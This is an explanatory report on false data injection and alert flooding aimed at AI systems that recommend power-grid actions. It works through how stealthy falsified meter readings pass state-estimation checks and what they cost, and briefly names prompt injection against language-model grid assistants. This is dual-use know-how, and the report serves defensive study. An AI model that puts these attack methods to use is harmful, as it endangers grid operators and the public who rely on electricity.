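# False data and alert flooding against AI systems that recommend actions on the power grid

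## What does a grid recommender do, and which data does it rely on?

A grid recommender is an AI system that proposes actions on the power grid for a human operator to accept, change or reject. Transmission system operators, the companies that run the high-voltage network of a country or region, have begun to use these systems to manage congestion, which occurs when a power line carries more than its safe limit or would do so after a single failure. The proposals depend on data about the grid. In a false data injection, an attacker replaces or alters measurements to mislead the software or people using them about the state of the grid. The recommender may then propose needless or harmful actions. An attacker can also target the human operators with an alert flood, in which alarms or requests arrive faster than anyone can assess them.

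### Line limits, single failures and remedial actions

The transmission grid carries electricity over long distances at 100,000 volts or more. Nobody can send power down a chosen line, because electricity spreads over all available paths according to their physical properties. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), explains that an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and that automatic protection or an operator usually disconnects it before the damage becomes permanent. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload those too. A chain of such disconnections can end in a blackout.

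Operators act before any line exceeds its limit, because under the N-1 rule the grid must stay secure after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), connect a windy region to a city, and each carries 60 MW. If one failed, the other would have to carry 120 MW, so this grid already counts as congested.

Operators have two main remedial actions, which are steps that relieve congestion. One is redispatch, which means raising output at some power plants and lowering it at others to change the flows on lines. In the example, plants in the windy region could produce 20 MW less and plants in the city 20 MW more. Each line would then carry 50 MW, and if one failed, the other would carry exactly 100 MW. The grid operator has to compensate producers for this. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at the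 Dutch transmission operator TenneT, adds that redispatch takes time because it requires lengthy communication with outside parties. *Operational applications*, part of the documentation for the open-source grid software project PowSyBl, says such measures cost some countries millions or even billions of euros a year.

Switching is the cheaper remedy. Inside a substation, lines and plants connect to metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the busbars together. For example, a substation might receive 80 MW from plant A and 70 MW from plant B and send it out over a short line and a long line, each with a limit of 90 MW. With the coupler closed, the short line carries 100 MW because it has less electrical resistance, and the long one carries 50. If the operator opens the coupler so that plant A feeds only the short line and plant B only the long one, the lines carry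 80 and 70 MW, which removes the overload without changing either plant's output. But if the short line then fails, plant A has no route to its customers.

Switching is almost free, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the grid. A test grid of only 36 substations has about 65,000 possible single actions, according to van der Sar and colleagues. No operator can examine that many by hand, which is the main reason for building recommenders.

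### From sensor to switching order

The data cycle starts with instruments at substations, which measure voltages and power flows and detect whether each switch is open or closed. A small computer on site, the remote terminal unit, sends these readings to the control centre. There the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects them, displays them and raises alarms.

Raw readings contain errors and gaps. State estimation combines them into one consistent picture of the grid, using a model of which lines exist and how they connect. It usually includes a residual test, which flags data when measurements differ too much from the values the estimated state implies. The estimated state goes to the energy management system, a suite of programs that calculates, among other things, what would happen if any one line failed.

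*AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a real-time assistant that uses SCADA data and the tools of the energy management system to anticipate problems, and sends the operator alerts with confidence levels. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how a dispatcher works with such a system. The dispatcher watches the grid at five-minute resolution and identifies the need for a remedial action, ideally a few hours ahead. The AI model then recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence value. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for a different action with conventional simulation tools. If the dispatcher accepts, a switching order goes to the substation or a redispatch instruction goes to the plants, and the next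 measurements show the effect.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues, reports that operators already mostly explore solutions by hand and validate their decision in a simulation tool. This simulation is an independent check against a poor recommendation, but it normally starts from the same estimated state as the recommender. If that state is false, the simulation will confirm an action that suits it.

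A day-ahead planning tool relies on forecasts of generation and consumption and on a model of the grid. Live measurements affect it only indirectly, so an attacker would have to falsify the forecasts or the model to mislead it.

### Optimisers, learning agents and language models

An optimiser uses a mathematical model of the grid to search through possible actions. The best-documented example in a control room is GridOptions, which TenneT developed for the evening security check before each business day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where demand for solar park connections is high.

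The program first calculates the flows for every relevant arrangement of the substations and every hour of the day, with the grid intact and after each single failure. It uses DC load flow, a fast approximation that leaves out voltage problems. It rejects any arrangement that leaves a busbar with fewer than two lines or in which one failure would cut off part of the network, so it would reject the split substation in the example above for both reasons. It keeps the remaining arrangements that stay within limits for many hours and links them into plans for the whole day. Each plan is a path through a graph that penalizes line loading and switching, and the program finds the path with the lowest total penalty. Since operators may care more about one penalty than the other, it repeats the search with many random sets of weights. It then runs about 20 to 30 contrasting plans through a full simulation,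 and the operator compares them in a table and chooses one.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but leave the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. The first deployment was more modest than the design because the full search took too long and a daily set of unfamiliar plans would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. TenneT instead gave them a fixed shortlist, which it tested against each day's forecast and revised at longer intervals, for example monthly.

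A newer optimiser from TenneT and its partners removes part of the speed problem. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real Dutch data for a highly congested day. Once the flows for each arrangement were available, the optimiser found every best trade-off within its set limits in under three minutes, including plans with little switching that a heuristic search had missed. The method treats forecasts as exact, so a false forecast will lead it to optimise plans for conditions that will not occur.

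A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step it receives a description of the grid, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated days, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action for each grid state. Training is slow, but a trained agent can propose an action very quickly.

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. At each five-minute step, it gives the agent the grid's connections, line flows, generation and consumption. The agent may rearrange a substation, switch a line, change plant output or use storage, with a default limit of one substation and one line per step. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the run fails if any plant or consumer loses its connection. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that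 these rules are looser than those of real operation because they do not require the grid to be N-1 secure.

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 with a 14-node test grid, and later rounds used grids of up to 118 nodes. One track in 2020 added an opponent that attacks power lines. The opponent changes the simulated grid but leaves the data correct, so success against it is not evidence that an agent can resist false readings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes the 2021 round, in which agents could call for human help as often as an attention budget allowed.

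Agents have placed highly in the competition both with and without learning. In 2022 the winning agent was based on AlphaZero, a method that combines learning with a search through future moves. The second-placed team used brute-force search after its own learning agents had failed to do better, and the third-placed team also used no learning. Many strong entries are hybrids, in which a learned policy shortlists actions and the agent tests them in the simulator before choosing one.

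The newest kind are language-model assistants, which accept questions in ordinary language, retrieve documents and can call conventional calculation programs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists several prototypes, including X-GridAgent for grid analysis, PowerChain for work on local distribution grids, and Grid-Agent, which plans a fix for a violated limit, validates it and can roll it back. In that survey's ratings, Grid-Agent only partly covers security, and the other two do not cover it.

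These assistants rely on text as well as numbers. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI risk in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical assistant that a transmission operator uses for incidents, maintenance planning and operational advice. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures, none of which pass through state estimation. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read.

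### What control rooms use in 2026

TenneT uses GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in any control room. The paper describes it as a standalone program with a simple interface that leaves every action to the operator. Koster, who observed TenneT's control room in 2025, also found that support went only from the tool to the human. The first version of GridOptions uses optimisation and does not learn from data. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions.

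Deployment elsewhere is at a similar or earlier stage. NESO, Britain's National Energy System Operator, reviewed software that optimises grid switching and judged the trials promising, but found that the products were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and were not integrated with SCADA or energy management systems. In the United States, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Energy was funding AI tools to support operators in real time. None of these accounts describes a reinforcement-learning agent or a language model advising the operators of a live transmission grid. On the evidence published by the summer of 2026, attacks on such systems are a problem to solve before deployment, but optimisers already in use could be attacked through the forecasts and models they rely on.

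The largest relevant research effort in Europe is AI4REALNET, an EU project running from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. RTE and TenneT take part. One of its two power-grid use cases is the congestion assistant that Mussi and colleagues describe. The other concerns the move from simulation to real operation, where data are noisy and partly missing. The project's software platform, AINETUS, combines Grid2Op with learning agents, alarm functions and an operator interface. Bessa's *AINETUS* gives April 2026 as the planned date for integration on a machine at RTE, with further releases planned up to March 2027.

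AI4REALNET has addressed false data and operator overload separately. Tjhay and colleagues developed perturbation agents, which are test programs that alter the inputs a recommender receives, but not the simulated grid, to measure how its advice changes. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report for the period to September 2025, lists such agents in a test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Mussi and colleagues require the assistant to avoid excessive alerts so that operators can stay focused. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GridOptions still needed a comprehensive assessment of hazards and vulnerabilities as a first step.

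AI4REALNET also studies rail and air traffic control, which have the same structure as the grid. In each case, a network has limited capacity, a control centre receives reports on its state, software proposes changes and a human is responsible for the decision. Swiss Federal Railways, for example, operates more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and its dispatchers must reschedule trains within minutes of a breakdown. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that decisions in the three sectors have much in common, most of all between rail and air, but that the consequences of a mistake are specific to each. A false train position or aircraft track would mislead the software in the same way as a false line reading on the grid.

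### Who might attack, and through which data

Possible attackers include hostile states, criminal groups, insiders, and outsiders who have compromised a supplier. They differ in what they can reach and how much they know about the grid. Tjhay and colleagues distinguish four targets in a learning system: the state it receives, the reward it learns from, the actions it can take, and the model itself. They concentrate on the state, reasoning that operators keep rewards and models in protected computer systems and can restore or retrain them, that the equipment that carries out actions has strong security, and that attackers know little about the grid's layout.

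The last reason is the weakest. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research on false data attacks in which partial or even outdated knowledge of a grid was enough to mount the attack. Those studies were theoretical, but they suggest that relying on an attacker's ignorance of the grid is risky.

In an attack on live inputs, the attacker feeds the recommender a false state ŝ in place of the grid's true state s. The recommender's policy π then gives the advice π(ŝ) instead of π(s). If the operator accepts, the action π(ŝ) takes effect on a grid that is still in state s. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) uses this model and assumes that the attacker does not directly interfere with the physical grid or with training. It also notes that the same mathematics describes the worst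 case of ordinary measurement error, so the tests are useful even to an operator who expects no attack.

In the two-line example, suppose each line really carries 45 MW. Losing one would leave 90 MW on the other, so no action is necessary. If the readings show 60 MW on each line, the recommender will propose redispatch that nobody needs. If each line really carries 60 MW but the readings show 45 MW, it will propose nothing even though the grid is insecure.

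Where the false value enters determines who believes it:

| Data | Who receives the false picture | What could still contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Field measurements and switch positions | State estimation, the operator's screens and the recommender | The residual test and independent measurements |
| Values passed from state estimation to the recommender | The recommender only | The operator's other screens |
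| Forecasts and grid models | Day-ahead tools and the planners who use them | Live measurements on the following day |
| Manuals, tickets and other text | A language-model assistant and its users | Original documents and staff knowledge |
| Training data and historical records | Every later user of the trained agent or stored plans | Tests on data from a trusted source |

Altering training data does more lasting damage than altering live inputs because it changes the policy π, so the agent can give bad advice even when every current reading is correct. Retraining in a secure environment, as Tjhay and colleagues suggest, repairs the policy only if someone notices the fault and still has clean data. Optimisers can have some exposure too. TenneT drew up the GridOptions shortlist by analysing many historical days, so falsified records could in principle bias it towards poor plans until the next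 revision.

Alert flooding can work even when the recommender makes no errors, and the individual alarms may be true. Marot and colleagues describe operators who already work across dozens of screens and have to rank and connect the alarms themselves. An attacker who adds more alarms leaves them less time for each decision, including whether to trust a recommendation. In the *SoK* scenario, which combines false data with operator overload, a compromised source leads the assistant to recommend an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it because it appears to follow procedure.

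## How can false readings pass the control room's existing checks?

The residual test catches faulty meters because their readings are usually inconsistent with those of neighbouring meters. An attacker can pass the test by altering several readings so that they are still consistent with one another. This is called a stealthy false data injection attack. Whether an attacker can build one depends on the equations of state estimation, how many meters they control and how much they know about the grid.

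### State estimation and the residual test

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses joined by lines. A bus is a point where lines, plants or loads connect, usually inside a substation. The simplest version is the DC model, the approximation that GridOptions uses in its search. It leaves out losses and voltage problems, so the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. The voltage angle of a bus is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. The angles make up the state of the grid because they are enough to calculate every flow.

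The measurement model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown angles and e the list of meter errors. Engineers derive the matrix H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying one row of H by x gives the reading that one meter would show without error. There are more readings than unknowns, and the extra readings make checking possible.

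State estimation looks for the state that fits the readings best. It minimises the sum of squared differences between the actual readings and those the state implies, and gives accurate meters more weight. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds 1/σ² for each meter and σ is the meter's standard error. The residual r = z − Hx̂ is whatever the best-fitting state fails to explain. The test divides each meter's residual by its σ, squares the results and adds them up to get a single number, J. If the meter errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which is the number of spare readings. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, such as 5 per cent, and the software flags any J above the value that honest readings would exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

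*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023) explains that after an alarm, an operator may return to an earlier estimate, or look for the bad reading, remove it and estimate again. A common method is to remove the meter with the largest normalised residual, which is the residual divided by its expected spread.

### A falsification that leaves the residual unchanged

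Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended a conference paper of 2009 in which they had first described the weakness. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, so that the control room receives z + a. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the new estimate is

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

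rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The residual is the same as before, so neither a stricter threshold nor any other test that uses only the residual helps. The error c can be as large as the attacker likes. The estimator cannot distinguish the attack from a real change c in the grid's state, because that change would alter the readings by exactly Hc.

Engineers had already developed methods for handling several bad readings that interact. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that these methods identify the bad readings in different ways but all rely on a large residual to detect that any exist. They also describe a looser attack in which a differs slightly from Hc. This increases the residual, but by little enough to stay within the margin that the test allows for ordinary meter error. Even an attacker who controls too few meters for an exact match therefore has some scope to introduce an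 error, though its size is limited.

### Three buses and three lines

In a small example network, three identical lines join three buses. A plant at bus 1 generates 150 MW, and consumers draw 30 MW at bus 2 and 120 MW at bus 3. Line 1–2 carries 60 MW, line 1–3 carries 90 MW and line 2–3 carries 30 MW. In units where an angle difference of 1 produces a flow of 1 MW, the angles at the three buses are 0, −60 and −90. The angle difference between buses 1 and 3 equals the difference between buses 1 and 2 plus the difference between buses 2 and 3, so the flows must satisfy P12 + P23 = P13.

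Each line has a flow meter with a standard error of 1 MW. Bus 1 is the reference, which leaves two unknown angles and one spare reading. The threshold for J at the 5 per cent significance level is 3.84. For simplicity, the genuine readings below contain no error.

If the attacker changes only the reading for line 1–3, from 90 to 80 MW, the readings break the rule by 10 MW. Least squares spreads this mismatch evenly and estimates flows of 56.7, 83.3 and 26.7 MW. Each residual is 3.33 MW in size, so J is 3 × 3.33², or 33.3, and the test raises an alarm. The test cannot show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are equally large. A change of less than about 3.4 MW to this reading would not trigger the alarm.

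If the attacker now reports 70, 80 and 10 MW for lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, J is zero because 70 + 10 = 80. In the notation above, c lowers the angle at bus 2 by 10 and raises the angle at bus 3 by 10, and Hc is (10, −10, −20). Bus 2 now appears to consume 70 − 10 = 60 MW and bus 3 80 + 10 = 90 MW. The attacker has made 30 MW of load appear to move from bus 3 to bus 2, and a grid recommender that receives this estimate will treat line 1–3 as 10 MW less loaded than it is.

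One trustworthy load meter at bus 2 reveals the false data, because it reads 30 MW where the false flows imply 60 MW. Adding its reading raises the threshold to 5.99, but J rises to 300. A trustworthy meter at the power plant would not help, because the false flows still add up to the correct 150 MW.

| Reported flows on 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 (MW) | Honest load meter at bus 2 | J | Threshold | Result |
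|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 30 (true) | None | 0 | 3.84 | Passes |
| 60, 80, 30 | None | 33.3 | 3.84 | Alarm |
| 70, 80, 10 | None | 0 | 3.84 | Passes |
| 70, 80, 10 | 30 MW | 300 | 5.99 | Alarm |
| 55, 80, 25 | 30 MW | 0 | 5.99 | Passes |

The alarm helps only if the control room knows which meter to trust. In the fourth case, the normalised residuals are 17.3 for the load meter, 12.2 for lines 1–2 and 2–3, and zero for line 1–3. The usual clean-up removes the meter with the largest residual, so it would discard the only accurate meter, and the three false readings would then pass with a J of zero. A single broken load meter would explain all four readings perfectly, so the control room cannot tell from the calculation that the other three meters are the false ones.

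The last row shows a different set of false readings, which a single trustworthy load meter at bus 2 would not expose. Flows of 55, 80 and 25 MW agree with a load of 30 MW at bus 2, but understate both the generation at bus 1 and the load at bus 3 by 15 MW. Trustworthy load meters at both bus 2 and bus 3 would determine both angles and make a stealthy attack on this network impossible.

### What the attacker has to know and control

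Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always carry out some stealthy attack. The three-bus network with flow meters alone has one spare reading, so any two meters are enough. For example, the attacker could report 50 MW on line 1–2 and 80 MW on line 1–3, and leave the true reading of 30 MW on line 2–3 unchanged.

On larger grids, a well-chosen set of altered readings can be far smaller than this. In simulations on standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, altering four readings was enough for some stealthy attack on every grid tested. Shifting one particular angle by a chosen amount, without disturbing the others, typically took about ten. Few readings are needed because each bus connects to only a few others, so a change in one angle affects only a few readings.

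An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise has a harder task. When the researchers picked 30 per cent of the meters at random, they could construct a stealthy attack in about 60 per cent of trials on the 300-bus grid but in only about 10 per cent on a 118-bus grid.

All these figures assume that the attacker knows H exactly, which Liu, Ning and Reiter considered a strong requirement. H changes with planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and the current version is normally available only in the control centre. Many of the meters are also physically protected in substations. Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that the attacks did not pose an immediate threat to real grids, and added that experienced operators might notice the resulting anomalies.

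The three-bus network shows why an outdated H is a problem for the attacker. Suppose operators have taken line 2–3 out of service, so that line 1–2 carries 30 MW and line 1–3 carries 120 MW. An attacker who has missed the change and adds the same 10, −10 and −20 MW will report a flow of −20 MW on a line that carries nothing, which makes J 400. Each switching action that an operator accepts from a recommender also changes H, so frequent switching makes stolen grid data go out of date sooner, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can read the switch positions as they arrive.

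### The full AC equations

Most of the early work used the DC model, but control rooms commonly estimate the state with the full AC equations. These include voltage magnitudes and reactive power, the part of the flow that oscillates between equipment and supports voltage but delivers no net energy. The measurement model becomes z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. The software solves it in steps, replacing h at each step with a linear approximation around the latest estimate.

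*Power Grid AC-Based State Estimation* (Jin, Lavaei and Johansson, 2018) notes that AC-based checks easily detect attacks designed with the DC model. However, the size of the attack matters. Suppose that the flow on each line of the three-bus network, in MW, is 300 times the sine of the angle difference, still ignoring losses and voltage changes. Reports of 70 MW on line 1–2 and 10 MW on line 2–3 then require 79.7 MW on line 1–3. The attacker's report of 80 MW is off by 0.3 MW, well within meter error. If the attacker instead reported 150 and 50 MW, line 1–3 would need to carry about 191 MW, and the 200 MW given by the DC rule would be off by almost 9 MW.

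An attacker can avoid the mismatch by using the AC equations from the start. Jin and colleagues give the exact condition as h(x) + a = h(x + c), where the true readings h(x) plus the falsification a must equal the readings of some other possible state, x + c. In the DC model the same a works in any grid state, but in the AC model the right a depends on the present state x, so the attacker needs up-to-date voltages as well as the grid's layout.

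The attacker does not need this knowledge for the whole grid. Jin and colleagues show that an attack stays hidden if the attacker controls every meter whose reading the false voltages would affect. Their simulated attacks passed the test even when the operator used robust estimators, which give less weight to readings that fit badly. These estimators protect against scattered errors but not against a false state that fits the readings well.

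Research on AC state estimation has found some advantages for the defender. Hug and Giampapa, in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation*, give a method for finding which measurements an attacker would alter to stay hidden with the least effort, and suggest using the grid's physical properties to protect it. Sou et al. (2013), in *Data Attack Isolation in Power Networks Using Secure Voltage Magnitude Measurements*, examine a check based on reactive power, which an attacker with full knowledge of the state can still pass at a single moment. The attack becomes much harder if the attacker can strike only once and the operator compares readings from several times. Gu, Jirutitijaroen and Motani (2015), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in AC State Estimation*, also use changes over time to look for attacks that the least-squares check misses.

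A stealthy attack is harder with an AC model than with a DC model, but still possible. Of the two obstacles that Liu, Ning and Reiter named, the need for knowledge of the grid has proved easier to overcome, at least in simulation.

### Attacks with limited knowledge

Later researchers have assumed that the attacker knows less and less. Du, Pierrou and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters*, propose an attack that doesn't require knowing the lines' electrical parameters. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in AC State Estimation* (2024) considers an attacker whose values for the line parameters and the grid's current state are both inaccurate, and derives conditions under which the false data still passes the residual test.

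An attacker can also use machine learning to learn from old measurements what normal readings look like. Operators of local distribution grids often lack both an accurate grid model and enough meters for conventional estimation, so researchers have proposed using neural networks instead. Afrin and Ardakanian attacked one of these estimators in simulation. They trained a substitute network on past measurements and the corresponding grid states, then used it to find which small changes to the readings would do the most damage. The residual test missed the altered readings in most cases, even though the simulated attacker had no model of the grid and did not know the target estimator's design.

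*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) is the newest work on conventional AC estimation. Liu, Wu and Liu report that early generated attacks on small DC grids often failed; in one study, only about 55 per cent passed the residual test before further refinement. Newer methods work on the AC versions of the 14-bus and 118-bus test grids. Liu, Wu and Liu tested three of these methods, and the ordinary residual test caught at most 5 per cent of the attacks.

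The attacker in these tests has past readings but no grid model. However, the attacker must be able to replace the telemetry between the substations and the control centre with generated values. This requires far more access than the classical attack, which needs only a handful of meters.

The generated readings also fit together too well. Real readings contain random meter errors, which a network cannot predict from its input. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore produces roughly the average reading for each situation, with much of the random error missing. On a grid with several hundred spare readings, real readings give a J of several hundred, and these attacks give a much lower one. The conventional test flags only values of J that are too high. When Liu, Wu and Liu also flagged values that were too low, they detected up to 99 per cent of the attacks with about the same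 rate of false alarms.

The researchers did not consider attackers who adapt to the new test, for example by adding realistic noise. The test also cannot catch the classical attack, in which the attacker adds Hc to genuine readings, because those readings keep their original errors and the residual is neither too high nor too low.

### Do alterations of up to 10 per cent escape detection?

Researchers who test learned recommenders must decide how far a simulated attacker may alter the inputs. Tjhay and colleagues let their two hostile perturbation agents make calculated changes of up to 10 per cent to each value. They took this limit from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which they say reports that AC state estimation cannot detect perturbations up to this size.

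This cannot be right as a general rule, because the residual test measures disagreement between readings, not the size of a change. Suppose an attacker alters each of the three flows in the toy network by 10 per cent. If all three go up, the reports are 66, 99 and 33 MW, which agree perfectly, so J is zero. If the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 go up and the flow on line 1–3 goes down, the reports are 66, 81 and 33 MW, and J is 108. This second set would pass only if the meters had a standard error of more than 5.3 MW, instead of 1 MW. The stealthy reports of 70, 80 and 10 MW pass even though they change the flows by 17, 11 and 67 per cent.

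Kumar and Sikdar's *Efficient Detection of False Data Injection Attacks on AC State Estimation* provides the best evidence for a version of the claim. They used AC estimation on the 118-bus grid and altered the line flows, power injection and voltage reading around one bus by between 1 and 10 per cent. The changes followed the a = Hc pattern, with H calculated for the current state. At full load, the residual was 0.00102 without an attack and 0.00095 with a 10 per cent attack, so a test that flags high residuals would not have detected it.

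This result depends on coordination, and Kumar and Sikdar assume an attacker who knows the network and can set the readings to any value. They expect only fairly small attacks to pass AC estimation, because H changes as the estimator moves towards a solution. The largest change they tried was ten per cent, so their experiment does not show where the limit lies. They took the readings directly from a power flow calculation and attacked only one part of the grid.

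The alterations in the recommender tests are not coordinated in this way. One of the agents built by Tjhay and colleagues estimates, for each input, whether a small increase or decrease would make the recommender's preferred action less attractive, then moves the value in that direction, up to the 10 per cent limit. It does nothing to make the altered values agree with one another, so the residual test would probably raise an alarm if an attacker sent them through the field meters of a grid with accurate instruments and many spare readings.

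False data could also reach a recommender after state estimation. *Generative AI for Cybersecurity of Energy Management Systems* (Zaboli and Hong, 2025) describes attacks at that stage on the energy management system's database and the operator's display. The residual test has already run by then, so it does not limit the size of the change. The perturbation agents act at a similar point, so the 10 per cent they use is a choice of test strength. A recommender that withstands it may still fail when an attacker makes larger changes after the estimate.

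## How can a false picture of the grid raise costs or worsen congestion?

A grid recommender can calculate correctly and still give wrong advice if the data it receives is false. The operator may then take an unnecessary action, leave a real overload uncorrected, or make one worse. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulations of conventional, non-AI dispatch software, which decides how much power each plant should produce. This software starts from the same estimated grid state as a recommender and chooses among some of the same remedies.

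### Three outcomes on the three-bus network

Suppose line 1–3 in the three-bus network has a limit of 85 MW and the other two lines have plenty of room. For simplicity, this limit applies only to the intact network, and the example ignores the N-1 rule. Two-thirds of any power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 flows directly over line 1–3, but only one-third of the power sent from bus 2 to bus 3 goes through bus 1 and over that line. Moving 15 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2 therefore lowers the flow on line 1–3 by 5 MW.

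An attacker can trigger a needless action by making the true flow of 80 MW on line 1–3 appear to be 90 MW. The recommender then has to cut the flow by 5 MW, so it proposes generating 15 MW less at bus 1 and 15 MW more at a more expensive plant at bus 2. If the second plant costs 40 euros more per megawatt-hour, the operator wastes 15 × 40 = 600 euros an hour. The true flow drops from 80 to 75 MW and no line overheats, so the physical grid shows no sign of the mistake.

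False data can hide an overload. For example, if a line with an 85 MW limit carries 90 MW but the reported flow is 80 MW, the recommender proposes nothing and the line stays 5 MW above its limit.

The same false readings can also make an overload worse. Suppose consumers at bus 2 draw 45 MW, of which an expensive local plant supplies 15 MW. Line 1–3 appears to have 5 MW to spare, so the recommender proposes switching off the local plant and replacing its output with power from bus 1. This would save 600 euros an hour and appears to bring the line exactly to its limit. In reality, the line is already overloaded, and the switch raises its flow from 90 to 95 MW.

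| Outcome | True flow before (MW) | Reported flow before (MW) | Advice | Predicted flow after (MW) | True flow after (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless action | 80 | 90 | Move 15 MW of generation to bus 2 | 85 | 75 |
| Missed overload | 90 | 80 | None | 80 | 90 |
| Worsened overload | 90 | 80 | Switch off 15 MW at bus 2 | 85 | 95 |

An error of 10 MW changes the advice only when the true flow is within 10 MW of the line's 85 MW limit. Raising the reading by 10 MW triggers a needless action if the true flow is between 75 and 85 MW, and lowering it by 10 MW hides an overload if the true flow is between 85 and 95 MW. At a true flow of 50 MW, the recommender would correctly leave the line alone whether the reading was 40 or 60 MW.

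### What redistributed loads cost

In each of these cases, the attacker leaves total demand unchanged but makes 30 MW of it appear at the wrong bus. Yuan, Li and Ren (2011), in *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems*, developed the theory of such attacks and tested it on a 14-bus grid. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) lists three ways they raise costs. The dispatch program may choose a needlessly expensive mix of plants, disconnect consumers (load shedding), or overload lines until they trip. An overloaded line can take time to trip, and Yuan and colleagues distinguish attacks aimed at immediate damage from those aimed at delayed damage.

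Most studies assume that the attacker leaves generation readings alone, because operators can easily check them with the control room of a large power plant. Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security*, point out that small solar sites often have no direct link to the control centre. They falsified both load and solar readings on a 118-bus test grid with a total demand of 4,242 MW. In the worst case, at times of high solar output, the cost of dispatch rose by 24,100 dollars an hour, or 18 per cent, from about 135,000, and the dispatch program shed 126 MW of load. At night, when the attacker could falsify only the load readings, the cost rose by 8,700 dollars and the program shed 76 MW. False solar readings alone added 3,250 dollars.

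These figures depend on the generous assumption that the attacker could alter each load and solar reading by up to 50 per cent. *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (2019) explains that an operator would easily notice a large change in load over a short time, and gives 20 per cent as the usual limit in the literature for an attack meant to go unnoticed. The simulation also carried out the program's decisions without human review. An operator would probably question the data before acting on a sudden recommendation to disconnect 126 MW of consumers, but would be less likely to notice a modest rise in generation cost.

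### When false data can overload a line

In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) examined whether false loads could lead dispatch software to overload a real line. They used a 24-bus test grid and, in 38 scenarios, gave the attacker control of every meter. At normal line limits, no attack caused an overload. When the attacker could alter loads by no more than 20 per cent, no attack changed the flow on its target line by more than 1 per cent.

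This test grid has a lot of spare capacity, so the researchers halved all the line limits to represent a congested grid. Some attacks now succeeded, and more succeeded as the permitted change in load increased. In a simulation with the full AC equations and load changes of up to 30 per cent, false data overloaded the target line and three others the attacker had not targeted, two of which had already been at their limits.

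Chu, Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that physical damage is hard to cause in *N − 1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*. They simulated an artificial 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas, using the N-1 rule and dispatch software much closer to a real control centre's. Attacks designed against the simpler software of earlier studies had no effect. Even at peak load, the most heavily loaded component carried only about 77 per cent of its limit, and the false loads did not affect any limit that was restricting the dispatch.

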